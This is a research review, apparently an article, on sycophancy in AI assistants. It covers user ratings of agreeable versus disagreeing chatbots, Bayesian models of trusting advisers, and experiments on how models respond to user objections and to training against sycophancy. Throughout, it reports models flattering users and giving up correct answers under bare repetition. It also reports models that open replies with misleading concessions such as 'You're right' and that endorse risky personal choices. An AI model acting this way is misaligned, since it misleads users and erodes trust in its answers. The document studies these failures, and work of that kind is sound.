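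Conlon and Schwardmann found instead that participants slightly preferred the baseline chatbot to the more sycophantic one. On five-point scales, they rated the sycophantic version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also asked whether they wanted the same chatbot for a later conversation, and the researchers acted on the answer for a small random sample. About 65% wanted the same one, and the figure was 1.5 percentage points lower for the more sycophantic version, a marginally significant difference. The difference between models was larger, with participants choosing to keep GPT-5.2 about 5 percentage points more often than the older GPT-4o.

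The two studies compared different levels of agreement. Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval, and people preferred approval. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a chatbot that already agreed a good deal with one that agreed even more, and people gained nothing from the extra agreement. Both results would follow if people like assistants to be about as agreeable as current ones. Users might still want more agreement when their own conduct is in question than when they are estimating a tax bill.

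Developers don't seem to be making assistants increasingly sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies, including some released in 2026. Every model raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it, but about three quarters were less sycophantic than the baseline chatbot, and sycophancy showed no significant trend after 2024. This test covers only an assistant's first reply. Neither it nor an experiment with four-minute chats shows how agreeable assistants become over months of use, or whether people who dislike excessive agreement at first come to expect it.

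The 24 students in Bo and colleagues' study rated the chatbot that corrected them and the one that misled them about equally for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment, and 71% said they had noticed no difference between the two. But with so few students, the study could easily have missed a difference as small as the ones Cheng and colleagues found.

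## How people judge an adviser who disagrees

When an assistant disagrees with a user, even to correct a mistake, the user may rate it lower, give its advice less weight on later questions, or consult it less often. Irritation alone doesn't make the user less accurate if they still follow good advice, but a user who stops listening misses corrections. Experiments show that disagreement can lower both an assistant's ratings and its influence, especially when people don't know how accurate it is. The evidence that disagreement reduces use is much weaker.

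### Agreement as a stand-in for accuracy

When an assistant disagrees with a caption writer about the date the Suez Canal opened, the writer may never learn which date was right. Without that feedback, the writer can judge the assistant only by comparing its answer with their own opinion. Judging this way makes sense for someone who is usually right, because advisers who are also usually right will tend to give the same answers.

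The user in the earlier example is right on 70% of two-choice questions. If errors are independent, this user will agree 54% of the time with an adviser who is right 60% of the time, 62% with one who is right 80% of the time, and 70% with one who is always right. Better advisers agree with the user more often, so agreement is a clue to accuracy.

Agreement is a weak clue to an adviser's accuracy, though. A 20-point difference in accuracy between two advisers becomes an 8-point difference in agreement, and the user would need about 600 questions with each adviser to detect it reliably. A user who counts every agreement as a correct answer and every disagreement as an error will also underrate good advisers. If this user is right 70% of the time, they would think a perfect adviser was also right only 70% of the time, so they could never discover that an adviser was better than they were.

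Pescetelli and Yeung propose that people use a better rule, weighting agreement by their own confidence. If someone is 80% sure of an answer and an adviser disagrees, the adviser still has a 20% chance of being right, so the disagreement should count against the adviser only moderately. If the person is guessing, it should hardly count at all.

Suppose a user feels sure about half of their questions and is right on 95% of those but only 55% of the rest.

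| Questions | Agreement with a perfect adviser | Agreement with an adviser who is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| User feels sure (right 95% of the time) | 95% | 59% |
| User feels unsure (right 55% of the time) | 55% | 51% |

Nearly all the useful information is in the first row. The user can also use it to recognize an adviser who is better than they are, because the perfect adviser's 95% is well above the user's average accuracy of 75%.

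Pescetelli and Yeung tested whether people can judge advisers in this way, with the task in which people decide which of two briefly flashed boxes holds more dots. They adjusted the difficulty so that everyone was right about 70% of the time. In the first experiment, 46 people received advice from four recorded advisers. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and two were right 60% of the time. In each pair, one adviser was always right when she said she was sure, while the other's confidence was unrelated to her accuracy. Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the rest got no such feedback.

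Overall, participants trusted the accurate and well-calibrated advisers more and moved further toward their answers. Feedback made no reliable difference. In the group without feedback, the differences in trust ratings fell just short of statistical significance, but those in influence were significant. With 23 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit of feedback. Still, it shows that people can learn something about an adviser's quality without being told the right answers, at least when the adviser's errors are independent of their own.

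### When advisers share the user's mistakes

Agreement becomes misleading when an adviser tends to be wrong on the same questions as the user. In a second experiment, also with 46 people, Pescetelli and Yeung varied advisers' accuracy and agreement separately by controlling how often each adviser agreed when the participant's first answer was right and when it was wrong. The last column of the table follows from those rates and the participants' 70% accuracy.

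| Adviser | Agrees when participant is right | Agrees when participant is wrong | Chance that participant is right, given agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% accurate, agrees 80% of the time | 93% | 50% | 81% |
| 80% accurate, agrees 60% of the time | 79% | 17% | 92% |
| 60% accurate, agrees 80% of the time | 79% | 83% | 69% |
| 60% accurate, agrees 60% of the time | 64% | 50% | 75% |

The accurate adviser who often disagrees is the most useful of the four, because she usually disagrees when the participant is wrong, and her agreement is strong evidence that the participant is right. When the inaccurate adviser in the third row agrees, participants should become slightly less confident, because she agrees more often with wrong answers than with right ones.

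Among participants without feedback, trust ratings depended on how often an adviser agreed with them, with no detectable effect of accuracy. Their answers did move somewhat further toward accurate advisers, although agreement had a larger effect. Feedback reduced the effect of agreement but didn't remove it. Participants with feedback trusted accurate advisers more, but they also gave higher ratings and more weight to advisers who agreed more, even when two advisers were equally accurate.

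A sycophantic assistant benefits from the same mistake. In the running example, if an assistant that is right 80% of the time starts yielding in half of its disagreements, its agreement rate rises from 62% to 81%, while its accuracy falls from 80% to 75%. A user who judges it by agreement will think it has improved. A user who weights agreement by their own confidence won't notice the problem either, because the assistant also agrees more often on questions they feel sure about.

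Pescetelli and Yeung's third experiment tested the confidence rule more directly. Its three advisers were all right 70% of the time and agreed with participants 58% of the time, but they differed in when they agreed with correct answers. A "bias-sharing" adviser agreed with 80% of correct answers when the participant was confident and 60% when the participant was unsure. An "anti-bias" adviser did the reverse, and an unbiased one agreed with 70% in both cases. The anti-bias adviser was the most informative because she supported participants when they needed it most.

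The 25 participants who got feedback trusted the anti-bias adviser most and the bias-sharing one least. The 23 who got no feedback trusted the bias-sharing adviser most, as the confidence rule predicts, though her lead over the anti-bias adviser was not statistically significant. The rule also predicts that they would trust the anti-bias adviser least, but they trusted the unbiased one least. So confidence seems to affect how people judge advisers, but the rule describes their judgments only approximately.

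Over many questions, a small bias in people's own judgment can lead to a large error in whom they trust. *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources* (Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang, 2025) shows this with a mathematical model of people learning about a series of political facts, such as whether masks slow the spread of disease. The people in the model never learn the truth, and they judge each source by how closely its reports match their own reasoning, which they wrongly believe to be unbiased.

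In a simple case, a person knows how accurate their reasoning is but doesn't know that it has a political lean. Measure a source's accuracy by the correlation between its reports and the truth, and its lean by the correlation between its reports and one side's position. Measure the person's reasoning in the same way. If that side's position is itself unrelated to the truth, then

apparent accuracy of source = true accuracy + (person's lean × source's lean) / accuracy of person's reasoning

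Suppose the person's own reasoning has an accuracy of 0.2 and a slight lean of 0.1. A partisan source with an accuracy of 0.4 and a lean of 0.8 will appear to have an accuracy of 0.4 + (0.1 × 0.8)/0.2, or 0.8. A neutral source with an accuracy of 0.7 will still appear to have an accuracy of 0.7. The person will therefore trust the partisan source more, although it is much less accurate.

The lean has such a large effect because the person's own reasoning is a poor guide to the truth. Even an excellent source would match that reasoning only weakly, so the person takes a slightly closer match as a sign of much higher accuracy. People in the model can also become overconfident in their own reasoning. Hearing from diverse sources doesn't necessarily help, because people judge every source by the same biased standard.

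These theoretical results depend on people having little or no doubt that their own reasoning is unbiased. Gentzkow and colleagues cite psychological evidence that people do underestimate their biases. The political conversations that Rathje, Ye and colleagues studied fit this account. People saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased, and Hedrih reports that they saw the disagreeing ones as highly biased.

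### Ratings of current assistants

Recent experiments suggest that an assistant can lose approval by agreeing less than users are accustomed to. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four "personas" of GPT-5.4-mini. The objective persona was told to be respectful, judge claims on their merits, and hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason. The soft-sycophantic persona was told to be supportive and disagree only gently, and the hard-sycophantic persona was told to agree even if that made its answers less accurate. The baseline had no special instructions.

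They first tested the personas on standard benchmarks. On one, the model answered a question and then faced repeated challenges from a user who supported a wrong answer. In a separate study, 200 people each discussed three policy proposals with one persona and rated that persona on five-point scales. The proposals were stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day workweek and a ban on single-use plastics.

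| Persona | Correct on neutral questions | Correct after repeated challenges | Respect rating, compared with objective | Satisfaction rating, compared with objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53% | 81.9% | – | – |
| Baseline | 54% | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 54% | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 54% | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

The four personas had about the same knowledge but differed greatly in how well they stood by a correct answer. People rated the objective persona significantly lower than the others on respect and satisfaction, and trusted it about half a point less than the baseline.

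This doesn't mean that people knowingly preferred an inaccurate assistant, since they never saw the benchmark results and the policy questions had no right answers. Their ratings may also reflect the assistant's tone. The instructions changed both its tone and its readiness to disagree, and Naveed and Fain point out that they can't separate the effects of the two. An assistant that holds its position might earn better ratings if it expressed disagreement differently.

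The ratings also give developers little reason to add more sycophancy. Neither sycophantic persona scored significantly higher than the baseline on respect, satisfaction or trust. The baseline already sided with users' stated views on 72% to 80% of benchmark items, whereas a neutral assistant would do so about half the time. With roughly 50 people per persona, the study could have missed a small improvement in ratings from further agreement. But in Conlon and Schwardmann's much larger experiment, people slightly preferred the less sycophantic chatbot.

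Lower approval did not lead to worse work in the one task where Naveed and Fain could measure quality. Another 198 people wrote two complaint emails, one about a wrong delivery and one about a noisy neighbor, and revised them after feedback from one of the personas. According to an AI grader, the emails improved under every persona, and the final drafts did not differ significantly in quality between personas. People who used the objective persona added an average of about 15 words, compared with 7 for those who used the soft-sycophantic one. But the emails were fairly easy to write, so there may have been little for honest criticism to improve.

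### Influence on later advice

Lu and Yin (2021) ran an earlier test with AI models in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*. They asked 301 people to predict whether participants in real speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. People made a first prediction, saw the model's yes-or-no prediction, and then gave a final answer, without any feedback on accuracy. The model's predictions came with no argument or commentary, so tone can't explain the results.

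In a pilot study, most people had confidently given the same answer to each of the first 20 cases. The majority was right on 14 and wrong on 6. Lu and Yin designed three models that matched the majority's answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of the cases, but all three were right 70% of the time. The model that always agreed therefore repeated all six of the majority's mistakes. The one that agreed least corrected all six, but it also contradicted six correct answers.

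For the last 10 cases, which people found harder, all three models gave identical advice. People who had seen the most agreement earlier were the most willing to switch to the model's answer. The gap between the high- and low-agreement groups was about half a standard deviation. The high-agreement group was also more willing to switch when the model was wrong, so past agreement did not help people tell good advice from bad. People in this group also thought the model was more accurate, more competent and easier to understand.

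This is good evidence that disagreement reduces later influence when people have no other information about accuracy. In a second experiment with 466 people, Lu and Yin told participants the model's overall accuracy on the first 20 cases, either 50% or 80%, before they continued. The stated accuracy then affected how much people relied on the model, but past agreement had no significant effect.

Pescetelli and Yeung's participants continued to favor agreeing advisers despite feedback, perhaps because the feedback was only a tone after each mistake. Participants had to keep track of four advisers in their heads over hundreds of trials, which is harder than using a single accuracy figure. The studies also differed in their tasks and advisers, so this explanation is uncertain. If it is right, an assistant's developer could reduce the penalty for disagreement by telling users how often the assistant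 is right on questions like theirs.

Feedback also matters when an assistant can argue its case. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students answered 30 two-choice questions on topics such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to defend. On the first four questions, it was always right for some students and always wrong for others. In both groups it agreed with the student twice and disagreed twice, so students could not judge its accuracy by how often it agreed.

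The third experiment had 420 students. Each student's fifth question was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence, which averaged 95%. The assistant always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how often it persuaded students who had talked with it. Others saw only a one-line hint.

| Feedback after each question | Assistant had been right four times | Assistant had been wrong four times |
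|---|---|---|
| Yes | 67% | 21% |
| No | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, students relied much more on the assistant that had been right. Without feedback, the difference was in the opposite direction and was not statistically significant. Jones and colleagues found the same pattern in two earlier experiments that used questions students felt unsure about.

Students who were told the right answers continued to trust and follow an assistant that had correctly disagreed with them. In the first experiment, which gave students this feedback, the consistently accurate assistant persuaded 80% of the students it disagreed with on the first question and 95% on the fourth. The researchers did not compare assistants that disagreed more and less often, so they can't tell whether feedback removes the penalty for disagreement.

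Feedback can also lead people to trust an assistant too much. Among students whose assistant had been right four times, 67% then gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of. Four correct answers are limited evidence of reliability, and even an accurate assistant is sometimes wrong. The experiment exaggerated this risk by having the assistant give a false answer on purpose to the last question, but users who trust an assistant still need some way to catch its mistakes.

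Even without feedback, people can sometimes tell whether an adviser who disagrees is right. In the first two experiments, students felt confident about the first question, which came before the assistant had any track record. When the assistant disagreed with them on it, they adopted its answer 84% of the time if it was right and 57% of the time if it was wrong. On the questions they felt least sure of, they were not detectably more likely to adopt its answer when it was right. Some knowledge of a subject therefore helps users recognize a good correction, but users often consult an assistant because they lack that knowledge.

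People's ratings of an assistant don't reliably show how much it influences them. Students in the second experiment, who got no feedback, said the always-wrong assistant made more mistakes than the always-right one, yet they followed both equally often. In Naveed and Fain's policy discussions, people rated the objective persona lower than the others but changed their opinions about as often with it (in roughly 36% of discussions, compared with 36% to 39%). Their confidence fell in 14% of discussions with the objective persona and 4% with the baseline, although the evidence for an overall difference between the personas was borderline. Counting changes of opinion can hide a difference in influence, because it treats someone who became more extreme the same as someone who moved toward the other side. But the results don't suggest that people ignored the assistant they rated lowest.

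### Objecting and leaving

It is harder to say whether users return less often to an assistant that disagrees, because participants in most of these experiments could not choose their adviser or do without one. Participants in Naveed and Fain's study could end a discussion early, but they exchanged about as many messages with the objective persona as with the others, between three and four per topic. Cheng and colleagues found that people said they were more willing to return to an affirming adviser than to a disapproving one, but this finding concerns stated intentions and one kind of advice.

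Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, examined 1,777 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real user chats from 2023 to 2025. In each, the user had stated a position and the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed it. Among users who replied, 20.5% objected after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. Huang also had a language model judge whether the assistant's position was correct.

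| Assistant's position | Users who objected to a challenge | Users who objected to an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Judged correct | 19.3% | 7.2% |
| Judged incorrect | 23.8% | 12.2% |

Users' objections depended more on whether the assistant disagreed with them than on whether it was right. But users may be more discerning than the table suggests. A different language model judged 144 of the challenges, and by its judgments, users had objected to 14% of the correct ones and 27% of the incorrect ones. The assistant also didn't challenge people at random, so the users it challenged may have differed in other ways from those it agreed with.

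Users may dispute a contrary answer to find out who is right, not necessarily to penalize the assistant for disagreeing. About four in five users who replied to a challenge didn't object. An assistant that treats objections as evidence of its own mistakes will often be misled, since people also object to many correct challenges.

Developers could miss this reaction if they test assistants with simulated users. Huang used a GPT-based simulator to write the user's next message in the same conversations, and its messages objected to challenges and endorsements at the same rate, 27.1%. Its objections depended mainly on whether the assistant was judged to be right. Testing with this simulator would therefore produce objections mostly when the assistant was wrong, while real users also object when it is right. Two Claude-based simulators responded to disagreement more like real users, though they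 objected far more often overall.

Real users were also more likely to leave without replying after a challenge than after an endorsement. This is the closest these records come to showing that disagreement reduces use. But some users may have left because the challenge settled their question, and the study did not track whether those who left came back.

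## Disagreement in conversation: how to word it and when to give way

Suppose the caption writer asks for some reading on the Suez Canal and mentions that it opened in the twentieth century. An assistant that knows this is wrong has to say so clearly enough that the writer notices and believes the correction. If the writer answers "I don't think that's right", the assistant has to decide whether the objection is a good reason to change its answer. Experiments suggest assistants often handle both tasks badly. Many of their corrections are easy to miss, and some models give up right answers for no reason while ignoring good evidence that they are wrong.

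### Corrections that readers miss

*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examines what models do when a user states something false while asking for something else. The researchers turned exam questions into false statements and put them into requests from a student looking for study resources or a professor looking for papers. They sent these requests to seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in five languages. The models pushed back in 65.3% of replies. They generally pushed back less often than when asked directly whether the statement was true, so they sometimes let errors pass that they could have identified.

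When models did push back, they were often vague. Typically, fewer than half of these replies contained an explicit refutation, such as "is false". The rest used phrases like "is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification". In 29.4% of all replies, the model mixed pushback with praise or confirmation, and the affirming part usually came first. Replies averaged about 47 lines, and only two or three of those lines contained pushback.

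The researchers then tested how well such replies correct people. They recruited 100 speakers each of English, German and Chinese and showed everyone five false statements, each with a model's reply. Participants thought they were judging the search terms the AI recommended, and had to pick out three, so their attention, like a real student's, was on something other than the error. They rated each statement's accuracy before and after seeing the reply. Each participant saw only one of four kinds of reply.

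| Kind of reply | English speakers | German speakers | Chinese speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit pushback | Belief fell | Belief fell | No reliable fall |
| Indirect pushback | No reliable fall | No reliable fall | No reliable fall |
| Affirmation, then indirect pushback | No reliable fall | No reliable fall | Belief fell |
| Affirmation only | No reliable fall | No reliable fall | No reliable fall |

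English speakers rated the false statements as inaccurate 46.7% of the time after explicit pushback, compared with 28.7% after indirect pushback. Even after explicit pushback, more than half of their ratings were neutral or wrong. The figures for German speakers were almost the same.

The odd result for Chinese speakers could be chance, since each language had only about 25 people per kind of reply. It could also reflect different conventions for disagreeing, or the higher education of the Chinese-speaking group. The researchers used real replies, which differed in more than directness. The explicit replies contained several refutations, while the indirect ones had pushback on at most two lines, so part of the advantage may come from how often the reader saw the correction.

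Readers can misjudge an assistant's position even when they pay attention to it. In the experiment on hedged, plain and emphatic responses, Wu and colleagues found a noticeable gap between the side the AI took and the side participants thought it took.

Developers can make models push back more. *Pushback in a Haystack* found that starting each reply with "Wait a minute" made models dispute more false statements and use less praise and confirmation. But some models also began to dispute true statements, so more pushback is not always an improvement.

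### Courtesy and reasons

Assistants may soften their corrections because people think less of advisers who disagree with them. Research on disagreement between people suggests that courtesy helps with this. *Conversational receptiveness transmits between parties and bridges ideological conflict* describes conversational receptiveness as language that shows thoughtful engagement with an opposing view. Yeomans, Minson and colleagues found in *Conversational receptiveness* that Wikipedia editors who wrote more receptively received fewer personal attacks from editors who disagreed with them. In another of their studies, people who followed a "receptiveness recipe" came across as better partners for future work, and readers found their messages more persuasive.

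People can find a message persuasive without being persuaded by it. Silicon Canals reports an experiment by Li Li Hwangpo, Hunter Gehlbach and colleagues that measured both how a disagreement felt and whether opinions changed. The 558 American participants read about a policy on climate change education and were then given a counter-argument, either alone or with one of two short framings. Both framings changed how the disagreement felt, and the plainer one had about twice the effect. Neither changed opinions more than the counter-argument alone.

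Martel, Mosleh and Rand (2021), in *You're Definitely Wrong, Maybe*, studied corrections of misinformation on social media. They found that it made little difference whether a correction was hedged or direct, or whether it included an explanation. The reader mattered more, with people who think analytically and with an open mind more likely to accept corrections, whatever their style.

These results seem to conflict with the advantage that *Pushback in a Haystack* found for explicit pushback. The difference is probably due to length. A short correction posted under a false claim is hard to miss, even if it's hedged, but a reader can easily miss a hedge on line 20 of an assistant's reply. If so, an assistant can be very polite as long as the correction is easy to find and the politeness doesn't sound like agreement. For example, it could write, "The canal opened in 1869, so the caption should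 say nineteenth century. It's an easy date to get wrong." If it wrote "Great point, though some sources suggest an earlier date" instead, the user might leave the caption unchanged.

The evidence on giving reasons is mixed. Explanations made little difference in Martel and colleagues' experiment or in Choi and colleagues' pension study, but responses with more facts and sources changed more minds in Wu and colleagues' experiment. Reasons are still useful because they give the user something specific to check or dispute. The assistant also learns much more from an objection to a particular reason than from "I don't think that's right".

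### How much an objection should count

Bayes' rule shows how far an objection should move an assistant. Suppose that the assistant is 90% sure of one of two answers, and then learns that the user believes the other. The user judges independently and is right 70% of the time. If the assistant is right, there was a 30% chance that the user would disagree, and if it is wrong, there was a 70% chance. The odds that the assistant is right therefore fall from 9 to

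9 × 0.3/0.7 ≈ 3.9

This makes the assistant 79% likely to be right, so it should sound less sure but keep its answer. If the user is right 95% of the time, the odds that the assistant is right fall to 9 × 0.05/0.95, or about 0.47. The assistant is then only 32% likely to be right, and it should change its answer.

| Assistant's confidence before the objection | After an objection from a user who is right 70% of the time | After an objection from a user who is right 95% of the time |
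|---|---|---|
| 60% | 39% | 7% |
| 80% | 63% | 17% |
| 90% | 79% | 32% |
| 99% | 98% | 84% |

When a question has two possible answers, the assistant should switch to the user's answer if the user's accuracy on similar questions is higher than the assistant's confidence in its own answer. For example, it may be right to defer to a historian of Egypt about the canal but not about the caption's grammar.

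If the user objects again without a new reason, the assistant should stay at 79%. Someone who believes the canal opened in the twentieth century will probably repeat it whether or not it is true, so the repetition is no evidence. An assistant that treated each repetition as an independent opinion would fall from 90% to 79%, then to 62%, then to 41%, and give up its answer at the third objection.

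For the same reason, the caption writer's first objection may carry little information. The writer had already mentioned the twentieth century in the opening message, and if the assistant took this into account in its first answer, it shouldn't count it again. It would learn something new if the writer had since looked the date up, quoted a reference work or found a mistake in the assistant's reasoning. The assistant should judge such a reason on its merits, and a good enough one can overturn an answer it was 99% sure of.

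Real users' objections seem to be weak evidence, on average, that the assistant is wrong. In the chat records that Huang examined, users objected to the assistant's correct challenges almost as often as to its incorrect ones, as judged by the main language model. On those figures, an objection multiplies the odds that the assistant is right by 0.81, which lowers its confidence from 90% to 88%. Using the second model's judgments, its confidence would fall to 82%. The judging models made mistakes, which probably hid some of the difference between correct and incorrect challenges, and we can infer little about an expert from an average over all users. Still, an assistant that drops a well-supported answer because a user objects without giving a reason is usually making a mistake.

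None of this applies to matters of taste, such as how playful the caption should be, where the user's objection settles the question.

### How models react to objections

Current models rarely give up facts that are easy to check. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) put 200 questions to eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, with their reasoning modes switched off. After each model's first answer, a scripted user pushed a particular answer three times, more directly each time. If the question had a right answer, the user pushed a wrong one. The table shows how often a model that did not agree with the user at first ended up agreeing.

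| Type of question | Model ended up agreeing with the user |
|---|---|
| Facts that are easy to look up | 1.3% |
| Logic puzzles where one clue refutes the user's answer | 6.4% |
| Logic puzzles where refuting it takes at least four clues | 29.7% |
| Contested policies | 13.1% |
| Personal choices | 77.0% |

On the harder puzzles, models conceded in 35.5% of conversations when they couldn't solve the puzzle, but in only 3.5% when they could. By the Bayesian standard, a model that is only guessing has some reason to follow a user who sounds sure, while a model that has worked out the answer has almost none. When Yang and colleagues ran two of the models with maximum reasoning, the models solved nearly all the puzzles and never adopted a wrong answer to one.

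In 84% of the conversations that ended in agreement, the model agreed after the user's first push, which is when it learned what the user thought. The later concessions in the other 16% are harder to defend, because the user had offered nothing new. Fallacious arguments and emotional appeals worked no better than plain repetition.

High agreement on personal choices is less worrying than high agreement on facts, since the choices are the user's to make. But these questions came from the mental health part of the test, and some of the choices were risky. Models offered crisis resources in 303 conversations, and in 53 of those they also endorsed the user's choice.

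This test can't show whether models give way too little, because if the user is always wrong, a model that ignored every objection would get a perfect score. Other tests suggest that models react to the wrong things. According to *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), models changed 4% to 11% of their answers when the user only asked "Are you sure?", and 15% to 34% when the user made an explicit false claim. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026), repeating a wrong answer once changed a model's answer 91.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% when one named speaker gave it. After switching, the model gave its new, wrong answer an average probability of 92%, so its confidence would not have revealed the error.

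Models should also hold more firmly to answers they are surer of, but the evidence that they do is mixed. *Who Flips?* (2026) reports that models were more likely to abandon answers they had hedged at the start. Yao and colleagues, however, found that when an objection names an alternative, most models give up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. They also compared models at different stages of training. Dropping an answer after an objection was largely absent from models that had only learned to predict text but present in every model that had been further trained to be an assistant, which suggests that the later training causes it.

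The most direct comparison with the Bayesian standard comes from a Google DeepMind paper, *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave each model two-choice questions about the latitudes of cities, then told it what another language model had answered and how often that adviser was right. They read the first model's confidence from its internal scores, which let them calculate how much the advice should have changed that confidence.

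When Gemma 3 12B couldn't see its first answer and received advice that contradicted it, the model changed its confidence about 2.6 times as much as it should have. When the advice agreed with its answer, it changed its confidence by almost exactly the right amount. The next table shows the confidence below which Gemma usually changed its answer.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Should switch if less confident than | Usually switched if less confident than |
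|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

On two-choice questions, Gemma usually changed answers in which it had 75% confidence when an adviser with 50% accuracy disagreed, even though that accuracy is no better than chance.

In a chat, however, a model can see its previous answer. Gemma changed its answer after 39% of contradictions when the previous one was visible, compared with 85% when it was hidden. Seeing the answer raised its confidence even without advice. This partly offset its overreaction to contradiction, and Gemma ended up slightly too confident after being contradicted. The adviser was another AI with a stated record, so the experiment doesn't show how the model would treat a user, and newer models may behave differently. Still, it shows that a model can overreact to disagreement for reasons other than trying to please the user.

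*BASIL* compares how far a model moves toward a user's opinion with how far it moves toward a third party's, which isolates the part that depends on the user. Atwell and colleagues found some extra movement toward the user in every model. It was enough to move a probability from 50% to about 52% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and to about 76% for the very small Llama 3.2 1B. GPT-4o mini moved a good deal, but only about a fifth of its movement was specific to the user, so counting all of it as sycophancy would have exaggerated the problem.

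Atwell and colleagues also checked whether models' probabilities were consistent with one another. They asked each model how likely an outcome was, and how likely certain evidence would be with and without that outcome. From these answers they calculated how likely the model should consider the outcome after seeing the evidence. If a model had already reacted too strongly to the evidence, adding the user's opinion generally made the error worse. If it had reacted too weakly, the opinion usually reduced the error by pushing the model in the right direction by chance. Sycophancy can therefore make an answer more accurate, so measuring accuracy alone won't reveal it. These tests used opinions that came with the question, and a model might treat an objection to its own answer differently. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found that ranking models by how they respond to a stated opinion barely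 predicts how they respond to a dispute.

Models can also give a user's evidence too little weight. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) waited until four small open models had answered wrongly, then gave them a note with evidence for the right answer. Llama 3.1 8B corrected 61% of its errors when the note appeared as a reference, and 54% when the user presented the same content as an opinion. Some discount is reasonable, since a reference is usually more reliable than a user's recollection. But when the user only asserted a wrong answer, the same model abandoned 71% of its correct answers.

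### Checking the answer again

An objection can be useful even if it is poor evidence, because it gives the assistant a reason to check its work. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) tested this with small open models on multiple-choice questions. After each answer, the user wrote "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model could then write a reply before giving its final answer.

The length of the reply made a large difference. When Qwen3-4B was limited to a few sentences, it corrected 12% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8% of its right ones, and its accuracy fell slightly. When the limit was about ten times as long, it corrected 43% and abandoned 14%, and its accuracy rose from 66% to nearly 72%. Many of the short replies ended before the model finished reasoning, so tests that allow only short replies can make objections look more harmful than they are.

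Lee gives a simple formula for whether objections help. If *a* is the model's accuracy before the objection, *c* is the share of wrong answers it corrects and *k* is the share of right answers it drops, then

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*

Objections therefore help when *a* is less than *c*/(*c* + *k*). For Qwen3-4B with long replies, this break-even point is 76%. Out of 100 questions, the model initially got 66 right and 34 wrong. After objections, it corrected about 15 of the wrong answers and dropped about 9 of the right ones.

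The more accurate an assistant is, the more easily reconsidering its answers can make it less accurate. An assistant that is right 95% of the time gives 19 right answers for every wrong one, so when users object, it must correct wrong answers at more than 19 times the rate at which it abandons right ones, or its accuracy will fall. The average user's objection can't be a reliable enough sign of error to achieve this, so the assistant has to check its answers itself.

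A model can change its answer without checking it. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* describes one model that redid its arithmetic under pressure and corrected itself, and another that switched without recalculating. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026), reasoning models sometimes switched to a wrong answer even though their written reasoning still supported the right one after eight rounds of pressure. This was the most common failure among the stronger reasoning models. Yang and colleagues saw no such failures on puzzles with their two models at maximum reasoning, so the problem probably depends on the model and the kind of pressure.

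A model can also mislead the user while keeping its answer. In Lee's experiment, OLMo-2 7B opened 80% of its replies with a concession such as "You're right", although it dropped only about 20% of its correct answers. A user who reads only the first line will think the assistant has changed its mind.

### Training that makes models stubborn

One remedy for giving way too easily is to train models to stand firm. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023), an early attempt, used training examples to teach models that a statement's truth doesn't depend on the user's opinion. The models then repeated users' opinions less often, and the larger ones stopped endorsing obviously wrong sums. But a model that learned to ignore opinions completely would not defer to the user who is right 95% of the time.

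*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) reports signs of this problem in a test on 1,000 questions that models had answered wrongly. The user suggested the right answer but added "I am not sure". Models fine-tuned on examples of resisting sycophancy accepted only 27% to 47% of these corrections, while models trained with the paper's own method, which rewards better reasoning, accepted 65% to 80%. Rejecting a hesitant suggestion can be reasonable, since the suggestion alone doesn't show that the user is right, but a model that went back to the question should have recognized many of these answers as correct.

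Ma and colleagues provide stronger evidence because their users gave reasons. They trained models to keep right answers when a user contradicts them, then tested whether the models still corrected wrong answers when given evidence. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on a set of fact-checking questions, and the effect of training it on both skills together.

| Training | Right answers dropped under pressure | Wrong answers corrected by a reference note | Wrong answers corrected by the same note as the user's opinion |
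|---|---|---|---|
| Standing firm only | −32.9 points | −53.7 points | −48.9 points |
| Standing firm and accepting evidence | −26.4 points | +0.9 points | +9.7 points |

Training the model only to stand firm reduced how often it accepted good corrections by more, in percentage terms, than it increased how often it kept right answers. But on questions about little-known people and works, the same training made Llama both firmer and more responsive to evidence. Training models both to stand firm and to accept good corrections usually reduced the conflict between the two skills, but every model failed to improve at both on at least one of the four sets of questions.

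One possible reason is that small models have something like a single tendency to change their answers. Ma and colleagues found that many of the same internal components were active when models dropped right answers and when they corrected wrong ones. Lee tried to suppress the tendency by adjusting Qwen3-4B's internal activity. The model stopped dropping right answers, but the share of wrong answers it corrected fell from 14% to under 2%, and its accuracy stayed the same. In this test, the model couldn't reason before its final answer. Lee found that the two kinds of change had less in common when the model could reason at length.

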